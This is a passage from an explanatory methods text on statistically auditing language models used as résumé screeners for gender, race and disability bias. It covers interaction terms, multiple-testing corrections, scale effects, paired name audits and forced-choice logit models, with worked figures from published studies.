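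The size of these coefficients is hard to judge because the conference abstract gives neither their scale nor the corresponding effects for men. If the coefficient for a high grade average is 0.2 for men, an interaction of −0.113 removes more than half of the benefit for women. If it is 2, the interaction removes about a twentieth. If the coefficients are in log-odds, −0.113 lowers the odds by about 11%. The 35% lower odds for high-achieving women correspond to −0.43, so the interaction would explain about a quarter of the gap between them and high-achieving men. The rest would come from a disadvantage that does not depend on grades.

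By contrast, Wang and colleagues found that their models gave grades almost the same weight for women as for men (a difference of +0.009, not significant), but gave general skills, such as critical thinking or speaking, different weights for different groups. One standard deviation of skill added 0.192 to the log-odds of a White man without a disability. The increase was larger by 0.129 (about two-thirds) for women, by 0.118 for Black candidates and by 0.138 for disabled candidates.

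By contrast, missing information counted more heavily against some of these groups. Some of the invented candidates had no work experience, and their résumés also lacked the descriptions from which a model could infer their skills. This counted heavily against all of them (−3.64), with a further penalty of 0.040 for women and 0.050 for disabled candidates. The estimate for Black candidates (−0.019) has a standard error almost as large as the estimate, though Wang and colleagues describe additional penalties for all three groups. At Malt, the model was more lenient with inexperienced women, so these studies show no general rule about how having little experience affects women.

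Wang and colleagues also examined where the differences arise by comparing ten pairs of models before and after post-training. Before post-training, the extra return to general skills was 0.031 for women and 0.021 for Black candidates. Post-training increased it by 0.081 for women and 0.087 for Black candidates. It also increased the weight on every qualification, so the extra return may have grown partly because the models had begun to respond to résumés at all.

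### Race and gender together

Product terms can also combine two demographic attributes. *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports how GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model several generations old, scored the 361,000 fictitious résumés mentioned earlier. The figures below are differences from White men's scores, in points out of 100.

| | White | Black | Race gap |
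|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0 | −0.303 | −0.303 |
| Women | +0.223 | +0.379 | +0.156 |
| Gender gap | +0.223 | +0.682 | |

The interaction is 0.682 − 0.223, or about 0.46 points. Among the groups in the table, only the gaps between Black men and each group of women are larger. An audit of race alone would have shown an average gap of −0.074, but not that the gap had opposite signs for men and women.

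In the later version of the study, which VoxDev summarises, most of the five models scored Black men below White men. Wang and colleagues found no such interaction in their 20 more recent models. Being both Black and female changed the log-odds by −0.017 beyond the sum of the two separate effects, with a 95% interval from about −0.04 to +0.01. Wang and colleagues stated race and gender outright, while An and colleagues used names, so the age of the models may not be the only reason the results differ.

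A group can receive the lowest scores without any interaction between its attributes. White men without degrees received the lowest hiring scores in Chupilkin's experiment, but adding up the separate disadvantages of being white, being male and lacking a degree predicts their score almost exactly.

In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) show how often audits confuse the two. They criticise a common criterion, under which a combination of identities counts as intersectional bias whenever it lies further from a baseline than either identity does alone. Suppose a model rates women 3 points higher on anxiety and Muslims 4 points higher on depression. A Muslim woman then lies √(3² + 4²) = 5 points from the baseline, further than either identity alone, although the two effects have only been added. In artificial data with no interactions, the criterion, used with the usual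 significance test, flagged an average of 66 out of 738 combinations. It can also miss real interactions when two effects pull in opposite directions. The remedy is to compare each combination with the sum of the separate effects, as a product term does.

### Many tests and very large samples

Counting the levels in the Malt design gives about 17 product terms for each of the two names and 18 for the bachelor's degree, or some 50 different terms in all. Hoffmann and colleagues test each one separately at the 95% level. If the model applied the same weights to everybody, we would still expect two or three of the 50 to look significant, and the chance of at least one would be about 92% if the tests were independent. The usual method also cannot test all 17 terms for one group jointly, because the 16 briefs provide too few clusters.

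The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Holm's method is less strict but gives the same protection against false positives. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 5% divided by one test fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. *Prestige over merit* (2025), an audit of language models as peer reviewers, applied Holm's method to interactions between an author's gender and the prestige of the author's institution. At less prestigious institutions, the penalty for female authors was larger by 0.6% in quality scores and 1.6 percentage points in recommended rejections, and both differences remained significant after the correction.

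Some results would probably not remain significant after correcting for the number of tests. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) tested for interactions between race and gender in résumé ratings from at least 13 versions of commercial chatbots. Two versions of Gemini gave significant results for well-qualified applicants to a human resources job, with p-values of 0.023 and 0.029. Both are above the corrected threshold of 0.004, which is 5% divided by 13. The study rightly calls these tests exploratory.

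Rahul and colleagues used their data to set the threshold for detecting an interaction. They had 13 openly available models rate the personality and mood of invented Indian personas; the models did not rate job applications. For each model, the researchers fitted an additive equation, then randomly flipped the signs of its errors 2,000 times. This preserves the additive effects and cancels the interactions. Each time, they recorded the largest apparent interaction. They counted a combination only if its interaction in the original data was larger than 95% of those maxima. On average, 22 of the 738 combinations passed.

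Another mistake is to test an effect separately in each group and compare whether the results are significant. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that job advertisements in "agentic" language, which uses words associated with assertiveness and competition, lowered women's recommendation scores by 0.82 on a ten-point scale and didn't affect men's. An effect that large makes a real difference between the groups plausible. In general, though, an estimate of −0.5 can be significant in one group and an estimate of −0.3 insignificant in the other when the difference of 0.2, which only the product term tests, is well within chance.

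In very large samples, by contrast, even tiny effects can be statistically significant. Judging by the number of pairs and the typical error of the equation, an interaction of only 0.012 points between a name and inexperience would have been significant if the Malt scores were all independent. Significance is then almost no evidence that an applicant would notice the effect. The same caution applies to the p-values below 0.001 in a study that uses 385,395 job advertisements.

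Working out how an interaction changes decisions is more informative. An and colleagues did this for a cut-off of 80 points, which about 35% of their résumés reached. Black men scored an average of 0.303 points lower than White men, which lowered their chance of passing by 1.4 percentage points. Compared with White men, Black women's chance was 1.7 percentage points higher and White women's was 1.4 percentage points higher. GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so a small average difference meant that a few applicants' scores changed by five points.

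### Interactions that come from the scale

Whether an interaction exists can depend on the units. In this invented example, a screener shortlists applicants with and without a degree from two groups.

| | Shortlisted without degree | Shortlisted with degree | Gain | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50% | 80% | 30 points | 1 → 4 |
| Group B | 80% | 94% | 14 points | 4 → 16 |

The degree helps group A more than twice as much in percentage points, but it multiplies both groups' odds by exactly 4, so the interaction in log-odds is zero. Group B gains fewer points because it starts closer to the 100% limit. An interaction can also appear in log-odds but not in percentage points. If a degree raises one group from 50% to 70% and another from 70% to 90%, both gain 20 points, but the odds rise by a factor of 2.3 in the first group and 3.9 in the second.

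The right scale depends on the purpose. Percentage points show how many more interviews a degree brings each group, which matters to applicants. Log-odds come closer to showing whether a degree adds the same amount to an applicant's internal score, whatever their group, before the screener turns that score into a decision. Researchers should say which scale they mean, and an interaction that appears on only one scale is weak evidence that the screener uses separate rules for different groups.

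Scores out of 100 have the same ceiling. Chupilkin fitted no interaction terms, but the published averages can be used to check for interactions. Adding the separate effects of each attribute predicts an average of 96.50 for Black women with degrees, the highest-scoring group, but their actual average was 96.37. The lowest-scoring group also fell 0.15 points below its prediction. Both shortfalls would occur if each further advantage added a little less than the one before. Since many of the hiring scores were already at 100, the ceiling could produce this pattern even if the model weighed each attribute the same way for every group.

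Rounding can also make an attribute appear to count differently for different groups. Suppose a model's unrounded scores for group A are 7.6 with a skill and 6.9 without it, and group B's are each 0.2 lower. Rounded to whole points, A's scores are 8 and 7, while B's are both 7. Lacking the skill then appears to lower A's score by a full point and B's not at all. Rahul and colleagues found that rounding answers to a four- or five-point scale created departures from addition in about 3 of 738 combinations, and that every method they tested gave more false alarms after rounding.

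Some interactions are harder to attribute to the scale. GPT-3.5 scored Black men below White men and Black women above White women, and stretching or squeezing the scale cannot reverse the order of two averages. The Malt estimate for inexperience also changes sign, from −0.026 to +0.045, so a ceiling cannot be the whole explanation, although the difference is tiny. The Malt penalty for having no platform history only widens an existing gap, so a change of scale might remove the interaction.

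### Splitting an average gap into its parts

Among real applicants, groups usually differ both in their qualifications and in how a screener weights those qualifications. The *Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition*, which the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder published separately in 1973, splits the average gap in outcomes between two groups into the parts due to each difference.

Take the invented screener again, and suppose that 20% of group A and 50% of group B lack the skill. Group A averages 8.0 − 2.0 · 0.2 = 7.6 and group B averages 8.2 − 2.4 · 0.5 = 7.0, a gap of 0.6. The decomposition first asks how much of this gap the difference in skills would produce under group A's weights:

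explained part = (0.5 − 0.2) · 2.0 = 0.6

The rest comes from the different equations, evaluated for the skills that group B actually has:

unexplained part = (8.0 − 8.2) + 0.5 · (2.4 − 2.0) = −0.2 + 0.2 = 0

Skills explain the entire gap, even though the screener clearly treats the groups differently. The unexplained part is zero because it is an average, and group B's higher starting score offsets its heavier penalty. The result also depends on which group's weights are used. With B's weights, skills explain 0.3 · 2.4 = 0.72 points, and the unexplained part is −0.12, in B's favour. The data do not settle which weights to use, so an analyst who reports only one version has made that choice.

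With real applicants, the unexplained part may also include qualifications that the screener saw but the analyst did not record. A balanced experiment avoids this problem by giving the groups identical qualifications. The explained part is then zero, and the whole average gap comes from differences in the starting scores and the weights.

The Malt estimates for Arabic names can be added up in this way, weighting each penalty by how often it applies. One-third of freelancers had one year of experience, one-third had distant skills, and one-fifth had each level of reputation and each daily rate. About a quarter of the pairs combined a preference for remote work with an on-site job. The four softer penalties in the table then contribute +0.044 points, the two harsher ones −0.021, and the starting score −0.026. The total is about −0.004, close to the average of +0.001 that Hoffmann and colleagues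 found; terms without published figures would account for the remainder. The average gap is near zero because small differences offset each other, so it would shift if the mix of freelancers changed. If most Arabic-named freelancers on a platform were experienced but new to it, the same weights would put them at a disadvantage.

### Statistical or taste-based discrimination

An interaction shows that a screener's weights differ without showing why. Economists' two standard explanations can predict the same numbers.

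In Phelps's theory, the employer relies less on a signal that is less reliable for one group. Suppose both groups have an average true productivity of 6, and a test should get a weight of 0.8 for group A but only 0.5 for group B. If an applicant scores 8 on the test, the employer's best guess of their productivity is 7.6 if they are in group A and 7.0 if they are in group B. For a score of 4, the guesses are 4.4 and 5.0. The test counts for less in group B, although the employer has no preference between the groups.

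Onuchic points out that economists disagree about whether to call this discrimination. Employers treat individuals with the same result differently, but the groups earn the same on average if pay equals expected productivity. Average outcomes can differ between the groups when pay or selection is not proportional to the guess. For example, an employer who interviews everyone they guess to be at least 7.5 would interview the A applicant with an 8 and reject the B applicant.

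Now suppose that the test is equally reliable for both groups, but the employer dislikes group B and takes 1 point off every member's score. Before that deduction, applicants with high grades score 7.5 and those with low grades score 5.5. The employer interviews applicants with at least 7 points. An A applicant with high grades gets an interview, but a B applicant with high grades ends up with 6.5 points and does not. Nobody with low grades gets an interview. In the interview decisions, good grades help group A and make no difference for group B, even though the employer deducts the same amount at every grade. The Chinese study reports this pattern for women, but less reliable grades would also produce it.

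The statistical account can fit almost any pattern of group differences. It would explain a smaller penalty for inexperience among Arabic-named freelancers if years of experience predicted their performance less reliably, and a larger penalty for a missing history if platform reputation predicted it more reliably. Testing these explanations requires separate data on how well each signal predicts performance in each group. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that the model infers competence from demographic cues, which is the statistical explanation, but they also attribute the slightly lower scores of female and Arabic names for remote jobs partly to "taste-based biases".

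A better test varies whether the application includes a direct and reliable measure of ability, such as a verified work sample. Adding that measure should shrink the gap in scores if the screener uses group membership to guess at ability (the statistical account), but not if the gap comes from a fixed dislike of the group. The extra penalties that Wang and colleagues found for women and disabled candidates without work experience fit the statistical account, but the researchers leave open whether the models' implied beliefs about the groups are accurate. Inaccurate beliefs are a third possibility, and they can produce the same interactions as accurate ones.

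An employer with a taste for discrimination gives up profit to indulge it, while an employer who discriminates statistically is trying to make money. A language model that scores résumés gains and loses nothing from the hire. When applied to a model, the two accounts describe patterns of scoring and need not correspond to anything inside it.

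## Paired audits that change only the name

In a *paired audit*, researchers submit two applications that differ only in one marker, usually the name, and compare the screener's decisions. This is simpler than a factorial design. Social scientists call it a correspondence study, and they used it on employers for decades before anyone tried it on language models.

### The design's origin with employers

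Some studies of discrimination sent matched pairs of actors to job interviews, but no two actors are alike, and the actors knew the purpose of the study. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) instead sent 4,870 invented résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002. Most employers received two stronger and two weaker résumés, and the researchers randomly gave one résumé in each pair a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one.

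Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White names and 6.45% of those with Black names, a gap of 3.20 percentage points. An extra year of experience raised the callback rate by about 0.4 points, so a White name raised it by roughly as much as eight extra years of experience.

Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, repeated the experiment on a much larger scale, with 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 large companies. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with White names and 23.0% of those with Black names, an estimated gap of 2.1 percentage points. A fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women had the same contact rate on average, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

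In both experiments, the résumés sent to one employer differed in more than the name, since an employer would notice two copies of the same résumé. Random assignment made the two groups of applications alike on average. A language model can't compare applications sent in separate requests, so researchers can send it copies that differ only in the name.

### Real teaching applications

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt at this in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, using 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They first had GPT-3.5 rate the original applications from 1 to 5. Black applicants received the top rating more often than White applicants, but White applicants received a 4 or 5 more often. These comparisons were imprecise and could not separate the model's treatment of the groups from differences in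 their qualifications.

The researchers then made eight versions of every application, one for each combination of four races and two genders. They changed the name, pronouns and title, and drew the applicant's college at random from three similar Texas universities. Each group had 20 full names. When asked, the models usually identified the intended race and gender, in most cases more than 90% of the time. Across eight models, all of them now old, women received moderately higher ratings than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates generally received moderately higher ratings than White ones.

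### Working out the gap for GPT-3.5

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) applied the design to 14 models. They took 6,006 real postings for entry-level jobs in the United States and built four pairs of applicants for each, for a total of 24,024 pairs. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The names came from the lists that the two studies of employers had used. The researchers gave each model one applicant at a time and asked for a "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview.

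When both applicants in a pair pass or both fail, the pair adds nothing to the gap between the groups. Only the split decisions matter. With GPT-3.5, the oldest model in the audit, only the White name passed in 953 pairs and only the Black name passed in 443. The gap is therefore

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 510 / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

in favour of White names.

*McNemar's test* checks whether chance could produce such a difference. If the two names had the same chance of passing, each split decision would be like a coin toss, equally likely to favour either name. In 1,396 tosses we would expect about 698 heads, give or take 19, and 953 is far outside that range. The test puts this into one number:

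χ² = (|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186

Subtracting 1 makes a small correction for counts being whole numbers. A result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

The coin-toss reasoning treats all pairs as independent, although each posting supplied four of them. Gao and colleagues therefore also used a *bootstrap*. They drew 6,006 postings at random from their sample, allowing repeats and keeping each posting's four pairs together, and recalculated the gap. They repeated this 2,000 times, and the middle 95% of the gaps ran from 1.82 to 2.43 points. Treating the pairs as independent gives a standard error of √1,396 / 24,024, or 0.16 points, and almost exactly the same interval, so the grouping by posting made practically no difference here.

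Gao and colleagues write that GPT-3.5's gap of 2.12 points exceeds the 1.6 points that Kline and colleagues found among employers, but the average gap in the employer experiment was 2.1 points. The 1.6 figure probably comes from a regression with interaction terms, where it is the gap for the reference profile, a man under 40 with no associate degree. GPT-3.5's gap therefore matched the employers' in percentage points but was larger when measured in odds. GPT-3.5 passed 91% of applicants, and at that rate a 2.12-point gap means that a White name raised the odds of passing by about 30%. Employers contacted about a quarter of applicants, and a White name raised the odds of being contacted by about 12%.

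### The later models

Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. Two of the nine gaps, those for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, are no longer significant after correcting for testing 14 models.

For gender, the researchers compared 48,048 pairs of men and women in 13 of the models. GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 points. Ten of the other twelve favoured women, and two showed no gap. The table shows results for eight of the models. A positive gap means the model favoured White names or men.

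| Model | Released | Said yes (race audit) | Only White name passed | Only Black name passed | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | May 2023 | 91% | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | 1,099 | 1,183 | −0.35 (not significant) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 48% | 381 | 527 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
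| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 (not significant) | −0.68 |
| Gemma 4 31B | March 2026 | 53% | 193 | 354 | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | March 2026 | 78% | 871 | 904 | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | 511 | 895 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

Split decisions can be common even when the gap is small. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave the two applicants different answers in nearly 12% of pairs, five times as often as Gemma 4, but its gap was close to zero because the splits went in each direction about equally often. It may have reacted to particular names in ways that cancelled out, or its answers may have been unstable.

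Gao and colleagues set the temperature to zero and call the resulting decisions deterministic. But in their medical audit, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) cite evidence that models can give different answers to the same prompt even at supposedly deterministic settings. They recommend repeating requests to measure this "noise floor". Random flips add about equally to both counts, so they don't create a gap between groups, but they make a real one harder to detect.

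In the race comparison, gpt-oss-120b passed 13% of applicants, but in the gender comparison it passed 45%, although the researchers built the profiles in the same way. Most of the other models had nearly the same rate both times. Gao and colleagues do not comment on the difference. It suggests that more than the names changed between the two parts of the audit, which is a reason to give that model's results less weight.

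Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five models, most of them newer, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They tested each of 12 applicant profiles with 40 names. In yes-or-no decisions, the models shortlisted profiles with Black names 0.2 percentage points less often than those with White names, with an interval from −0.5 to +0.2. For these profiles, that rules out an average gap across the five models as large as GPT-3.5's or Llama's. But with only 12 profiles, the result depends heavily on how many were borderline. A name can change a decision only if the applicant is close to the model's cut-off, so a set of clearly strong and clearly weak profiles would produce a small gap even in a model that favours one group.

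### What the pairs leave out

A paired audit isolates the effect of one marker because the two applications are otherwise identical. For the same reason, it can't measure the weights on the other attributes. The audit of GPT-3.5 shows how much a White name helped an applicant, but not whether grades affected the model's output.

The gap is also an average over all the applications in the audit, so it cannot show whether a model applies the same rules to both groups. Gao and colleagues varied education and work history from pair to pair, so their data might be enough to test whether the gap depends on those attributes, but they report only the averages.

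Bertrand and Mullainathan also varied résumé quality. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate by 2.29 percentage points for White names and 0.51 points for Black names, and they conclude that Black applicants gain less from better credentials. The difference between these gains is 1.78 points, with a standard error of about 1.6 points if we treat the résumés as independent, so this comparison alone is weak evidence of unequal returns. Sorting the résumés by predicted callback rate instead gives a larger difference, 3.19 points, but its standard error is about 2.0. The experiment's nearly 5,000 résumés were too few to estimate the difference precisely, because estimating an interaction takes far more data than estimating an average gap.

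Comparing two names also doesn't show whether the screener rewards one or penalises the other. *Fairness Is Not Enough* added a nameless copy of each résumé. One version of Claude rated a well-qualified human resources résumé higher with a Black, Hispanic or White name than with none, while a version of Gemini rated an underqualified résumé lower with any of the three. A test that compared only the named résumés could have missed both effects. The nameless copy is not a perfectly neutral baseline, however, because a résumé without a name is unusual.

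A model that is not given names would pass a paired audit perfectly but could still treat groups differently. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious markers from the teaching applications, the differences in pass rates between groups hardly changed. Race and gender were still fairly easy to predict from the remaining text.

### What a name signals

Names can signal social class as well as race. Among girls born in Massachusetts, about 92% of those with the White names that Bertrand and Mullainathan used had mothers who had finished high school, compared with 61% of those with the Black names. An employer who cared only about class might therefore have favoured the White names too.

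Bertrand and Mullainathan checked whether, within each group, names whose bearers had better-educated mothers received more callbacks. The correlation was slightly negative in all four groups. This is only weak evidence against the class explanation, because each group had at most nine names.

Class also affects how clearly a name signals race. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, found that people were less likely to perceive names such as Jalen and Nia as Black than names such as DaShawn and Tanisha. Names like Jalen and Nia are more common among the children of highly educated Black mothers. Researchers who choose the most recognisable names therefore tend to select ones associated with less education, but choosing other names weakens the signal of race. Paired audits estimate the effect of the names they use, and a Black applicant called Emily might be treated quite differently.

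An audit needs several names per group because the result for one name may not represent the group. In the 2004 experiment, résumés with the name Ebony received callbacks 9.6% of the time and those with the name Emily 7.9%, so an audit of those two names alone would have found an advantage for the Black name. The rate for Aisha, also a Black name, was 2.2%. Chance could account for much of this variation, since each female name appeared on only about 200 résumés. Kline and colleagues ran a larger experiment and detected no effect of individual first names within groups.

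Language models may be more sensitive to particular names. In *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), an audit of investment decisions, the average amounts for different names in the same group varied about 1.5 times as much as sampling noise would produce. Leaving out a single name reversed the estimated effect of the applicant's origin in 13 of 16 runs, though the reversed effects were all at most 0.10 standard deviations. But Vohra and Ravikiran found that leaving out any one of their 40 names moved their main estimates by no more than 0.02.

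This matters for the 14-model audit because all of its race gaps are smaller than 0.10 standard deviations. The bootstrap resamples postings but keeps the same names, so its intervals show how the gap might change with other jobs, not with other names. Clustering by name as well would show whether the smaller gaps, such as Gemma's 0.67 points, depend on a few names that the model scores unusually high or low.

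Even a long list of names tests only one way of conveying race. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) asked models for medical, salary and legal advice, signalling the user's race through names, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit statement. The differences between Black and White users varied in size, and sometimes in direction, depending on the cue. Dialect and explicit statements often produced an average difference, but names usually produced little or none.

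Three separate lists of names changed the models' answers in almost the same way, with a correlation of about 0.99. But Black and White names also changed the answers in almost the same way as each other, again with a correlation of about 0.99. Much of the agreement between the lists may therefore come from adding any name at all, so it is weak evidence that the lists would give the same racial gap.

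### One-word answers without reasoning

Gao and colleagues required one-word answers and switched off the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. This makes a large audit cheap to run and easy to score, but an employer might let the model reason first, ask for a written assessment or interview only the highest scorers. A screener that passes 91% of applicants would also be of little help to an employer with ten interview slots.

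Evidence on whether reasoning or writing before rating applicants changes the gaps is limited. Vohra and Ravikiran reran part of their hiring audit with reasoning switched on in two models. The advantage for Black names fell from 0.075 to 0.009 points on a 1-to-5 scale, but the intervals around the two estimates overlap, and they call the rerun exploratory. In the teaching audit, Gaebler and colleagues removed the summary GPT-3.5 wrote before giving its ratings, and the gaps stayed about the same.

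The prompt in the 14-model audit also gave the models little information. It included the employer's name, job title, location and posting date, but did not describe the work or its requirements. If a model uses names to infer missing information, as in the statistical account of discrimination, names could matter more here than in a full application. The audit did not vary the amount of information, so it cannot show whether this happened.

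### Why the direction changed

Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training moved models away from the pro-White patterns in their training text, first towards favouring Black names and then towards neutrality. This is plausible, but their design does not test it, because the models also differ in size, developer and training data. GPT-3.5 is the only model from 2023, so the claim of a reversal between generations depends on one older model.

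Audits of older models have had mixed results. Gaebler and colleagues, whose audit included Claude 2, from 2023, and a slightly later version of GPT-3.5, found that their models generally favoured women and minority candidates. An and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 scored women above men, while in the 14-model audit it favoured men. The task and the form of the answer may matter as much as the model's age. A direct test of the hypothesis has to compare the same model before and after post-training, as Wang and colleagues did with ten pairs of models.

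## Choices between candidates, and how the response format changes the weights

An employer with one vacancy has to choose between applicants, which is a different task from scoring each one separately. In a *forced choice*, the screener sees two or more candidates together and must pick one, so the screener can't give everyone the same high score. However, the result can depend on who else is on the list and the order in which the candidates appear.

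### From values to choice probabilities

Economists analyse choices with a *random-utility model*, which gives each candidate *i* a value:

U*ᵢ* = V*ᵢ* + ε*ᵢ*, where V*ᵢ* = Σ*ₖ* β*ₖ* · x*ᵢₖ*

Here x*ᵢₖ* are the candidate's attributes, β*ₖ* are the weights and ε*ᵢ* is noise, meaning everything that affects the choice but isn't in the equation. The screener picks the candidate with the highest U. If the noise is independent for each candidate and follows a skewed bell curve called the Gumbel distribution, the chance of choosing A over B is

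P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V_A − V_B)))

This is the *logit* model. A difference in value of 0 gives each candidate a 50% chance of being chosen, a difference of 1 gives the higher-valued one a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%.

Wang and colleagues fitted this model to the choices of 20 post-trained language models. A year of work experience had a weight of 0.522, a year of education 0.122, and one standard deviation of grades 0.467. If candidate A has one more year of experience than B, and B has two more years of education, the difference in value is 0.522 − 2 · 0.122 = 0.278, so A's chance of being chosen is 57%. If B's grades are also one standard deviation higher, the difference becomes −0.189 and A's chance falls to 45%.

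Logit weights are measured relative to the noise. Doubling all of a screener's weights has the same effect on its choices as halving the noise, so a screener with larger weights may simply choose more consistently. The ratio between two weights avoids this problem because the noise affects both equally.

### Percentage points and trade-offs

Conjoint studies in political science usually report the *average marginal component effect*. This is the change in a candidate's chance of selection when one attribute changes, averaged over the candidate's other attributes and over the opponents:

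effect of *k* = average of [ P(chosen with *k*) − P(chosen without *k*) ]

It is an implicit weight measured on a choice instead of a score. In a randomised experiment, researchers can estimate it by subtracting one selection rate from another, without assuming a logit model.

The same screener can show a larger effect in an experiment with closely matched candidates. In an even match, Wang and colleagues' weight of 0.119 for being female raises a candidate's chance of being chosen from 50% to 53%, but it adds only 1.1 points for a candidate who would otherwise have a 10% chance.

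The ratio of two weights shows how much of one attribute makes up for another. When one of the attributes is a price, economists call the ratio *willingness to pay*:

willingness to pay for *k* = −β*ₖ* / β(price)

Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, used language models' choices between hotel rooms to estimate the dollar value they place on a room's features. For example, if a harbour view adds 0.6 to a room's value and every extra 100 Hong Kong dollars takes away 0.2, the view is worth 300 dollars. The three larger models gave usable estimates, generally above those for human guests. Four smaller models tended to pick the first room whatever it offered, and some of their estimates implied that they preferred higher prices, so their estimates weren't usable.

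Ratios can also mislead when price has no consistent effect. At Malt, rates above and below the target both lowered scores, so no single ratio describes the trade-off between money and skill.

How large a demographic effect seems also depends on the attribute it is compared with. Wang and colleagues compare the advantage for women with about one year of education (0.119 / 0.122), but the same advantage is worth less than three months of work experience (0.119 / 0.522). The advantage for Black candidates was worth about eight months of education but less than two months of experience. The comparison with education makes these effects sound large partly because the models gave a year of education so little weight.

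### Hiring choices before and after post-training

Wang and colleagues built their candidates from US government data on 177 occupations. They generated 100 profiles per occupation and made eight versions of each, one for every combination of two genders, two races and two disability statuses. They then drew 400 pairs of candidates per occupation, always from two different profiles, and asked each model to answer "1" or "2". Each of the 29 models judged 70,800 pairs. Twenty of the models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had post-training, and the other nine were *base models*, which had none.

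All 20 post-trained models favoured women and 18 favoured Black candidates. Disabled candidates did worse on average (−0.066), but some models favoured them.

The researchers also fitted the equation to each model separately and combined the results in a *random-effects meta-analysis*, which assumes that the true effect differs between models and estimates its average and spread. The averages were 0.123 for women, 0.088 for Black candidates and −0.060 for disabled candidates, close to the pooled estimates. The method treats the models as independent, but eight of the 20 belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, so the averages partly reflect how one company trains its models.

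The ten before-and-after pairs of models isolate the effect of post-training. The table gives their weights in log-odds.

| Attribute | Before | After | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 0.026 | 0.126 | 5.0 |
| Black | 0.019 | 0.096 | 5.1 |
| Disabled | −0.035 | −0.087 | 2.5 |
| One year of education | 0.021 | 0.097 | 4.5 |
| One year of experience | 0.094 | 0.399 | 4.3 |
| Grades, one standard deviation | 0.142 | 0.496 | 3.5 |
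| Technology skills | 0.088 | 0.295 | 3.4 |
| General skills, one standard deviation | 0.074 | 0.304 | 4.1 |

The study reports these changes as increases of 396% in the advantage for women, 413% in the advantage for Black candidates and 152% in the penalty for disability. Its title says that alignment, another name for this kind of post-training, "amplifies" the role of these attributes, which is true of their effect on who gets chosen. In an even match, being female raised a candidate's chance from 50% to 50.6% before post-training and to 53.2% after.

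But the weights on qualifications grew by similar factors, as they would if post-training had mainly made the models' choices less noisy. Relative to work experience, post-training changed the weights on gender and race very little and reduced the weight on disability. Being female was worth 3.3 months of experience before post-training and 3.8 months after it. The advantage for Black candidates rose from 2.4 to 2.9 months, and the disability penalty shrank from 4.4 to 2.6 months.

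The base models' weights are also an unreliable baseline. The equation explained essentially none of their choices (a pseudo-R² of −0.003, compared with 0.289 for the post-trained models). Their weights may be small more because the models failed to do the task than because they had no preferences.

The weights of the post-trained models also varied with the occupation. The female advantage was larger by 0.023 for each standard deviation increase in the logarithm of hourly wages, rising from about 0.10 in occupations one standard deviation below the average to 0.14 in those one above. The disability penalty was about 0.04 in the occupations with the fewest disabled workers and 0.10 in those with the most. The disability result is less certain, because its p-value of 0.020 would not be significant after correction for the nine demographic interactions the researchers tested.

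The largest of these occupational differences was in the weight of a year of work experience, which was 0.57 in an occupation with average wages and 0.46 in one with wages a standard deviation higher. An audit of only low-paid jobs would therefore overstate the weight the same models give to experience in better-paid ones.

### Men and women side by side

In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, Rozado (2025) ran a simpler forced-choice test on 22 models, which are now old. For each of 70 professions, language models wrote ten CVs and ten job descriptions. Rozado gave each model a job description and two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asked which candidate was more qualified. Rozado then swapped the names and asked again, so any difference in quality between the CVs would help each gender once.

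In 30,800 choices, the models picked the woman 56.9% of the time. Every model picked women more often than men, and so did the models combined in every profession, although the difference for carpenters was not significant. Adding a line that stated each candidate's gender raised the figure to 58.9%. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and alternated which label stood for the man, the gap disappeared.

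In log-odds, 56.9% is about 0.28, more than twice the 0.119 in Wang and colleagues' study. The two studies used different models, prompts and résumés, so the reason for the difference is unclear. Wang and colleagues stated gender outright, but this is unlikely to explain their smaller figure, because stating gender increased the gap in Rozado's experiment.

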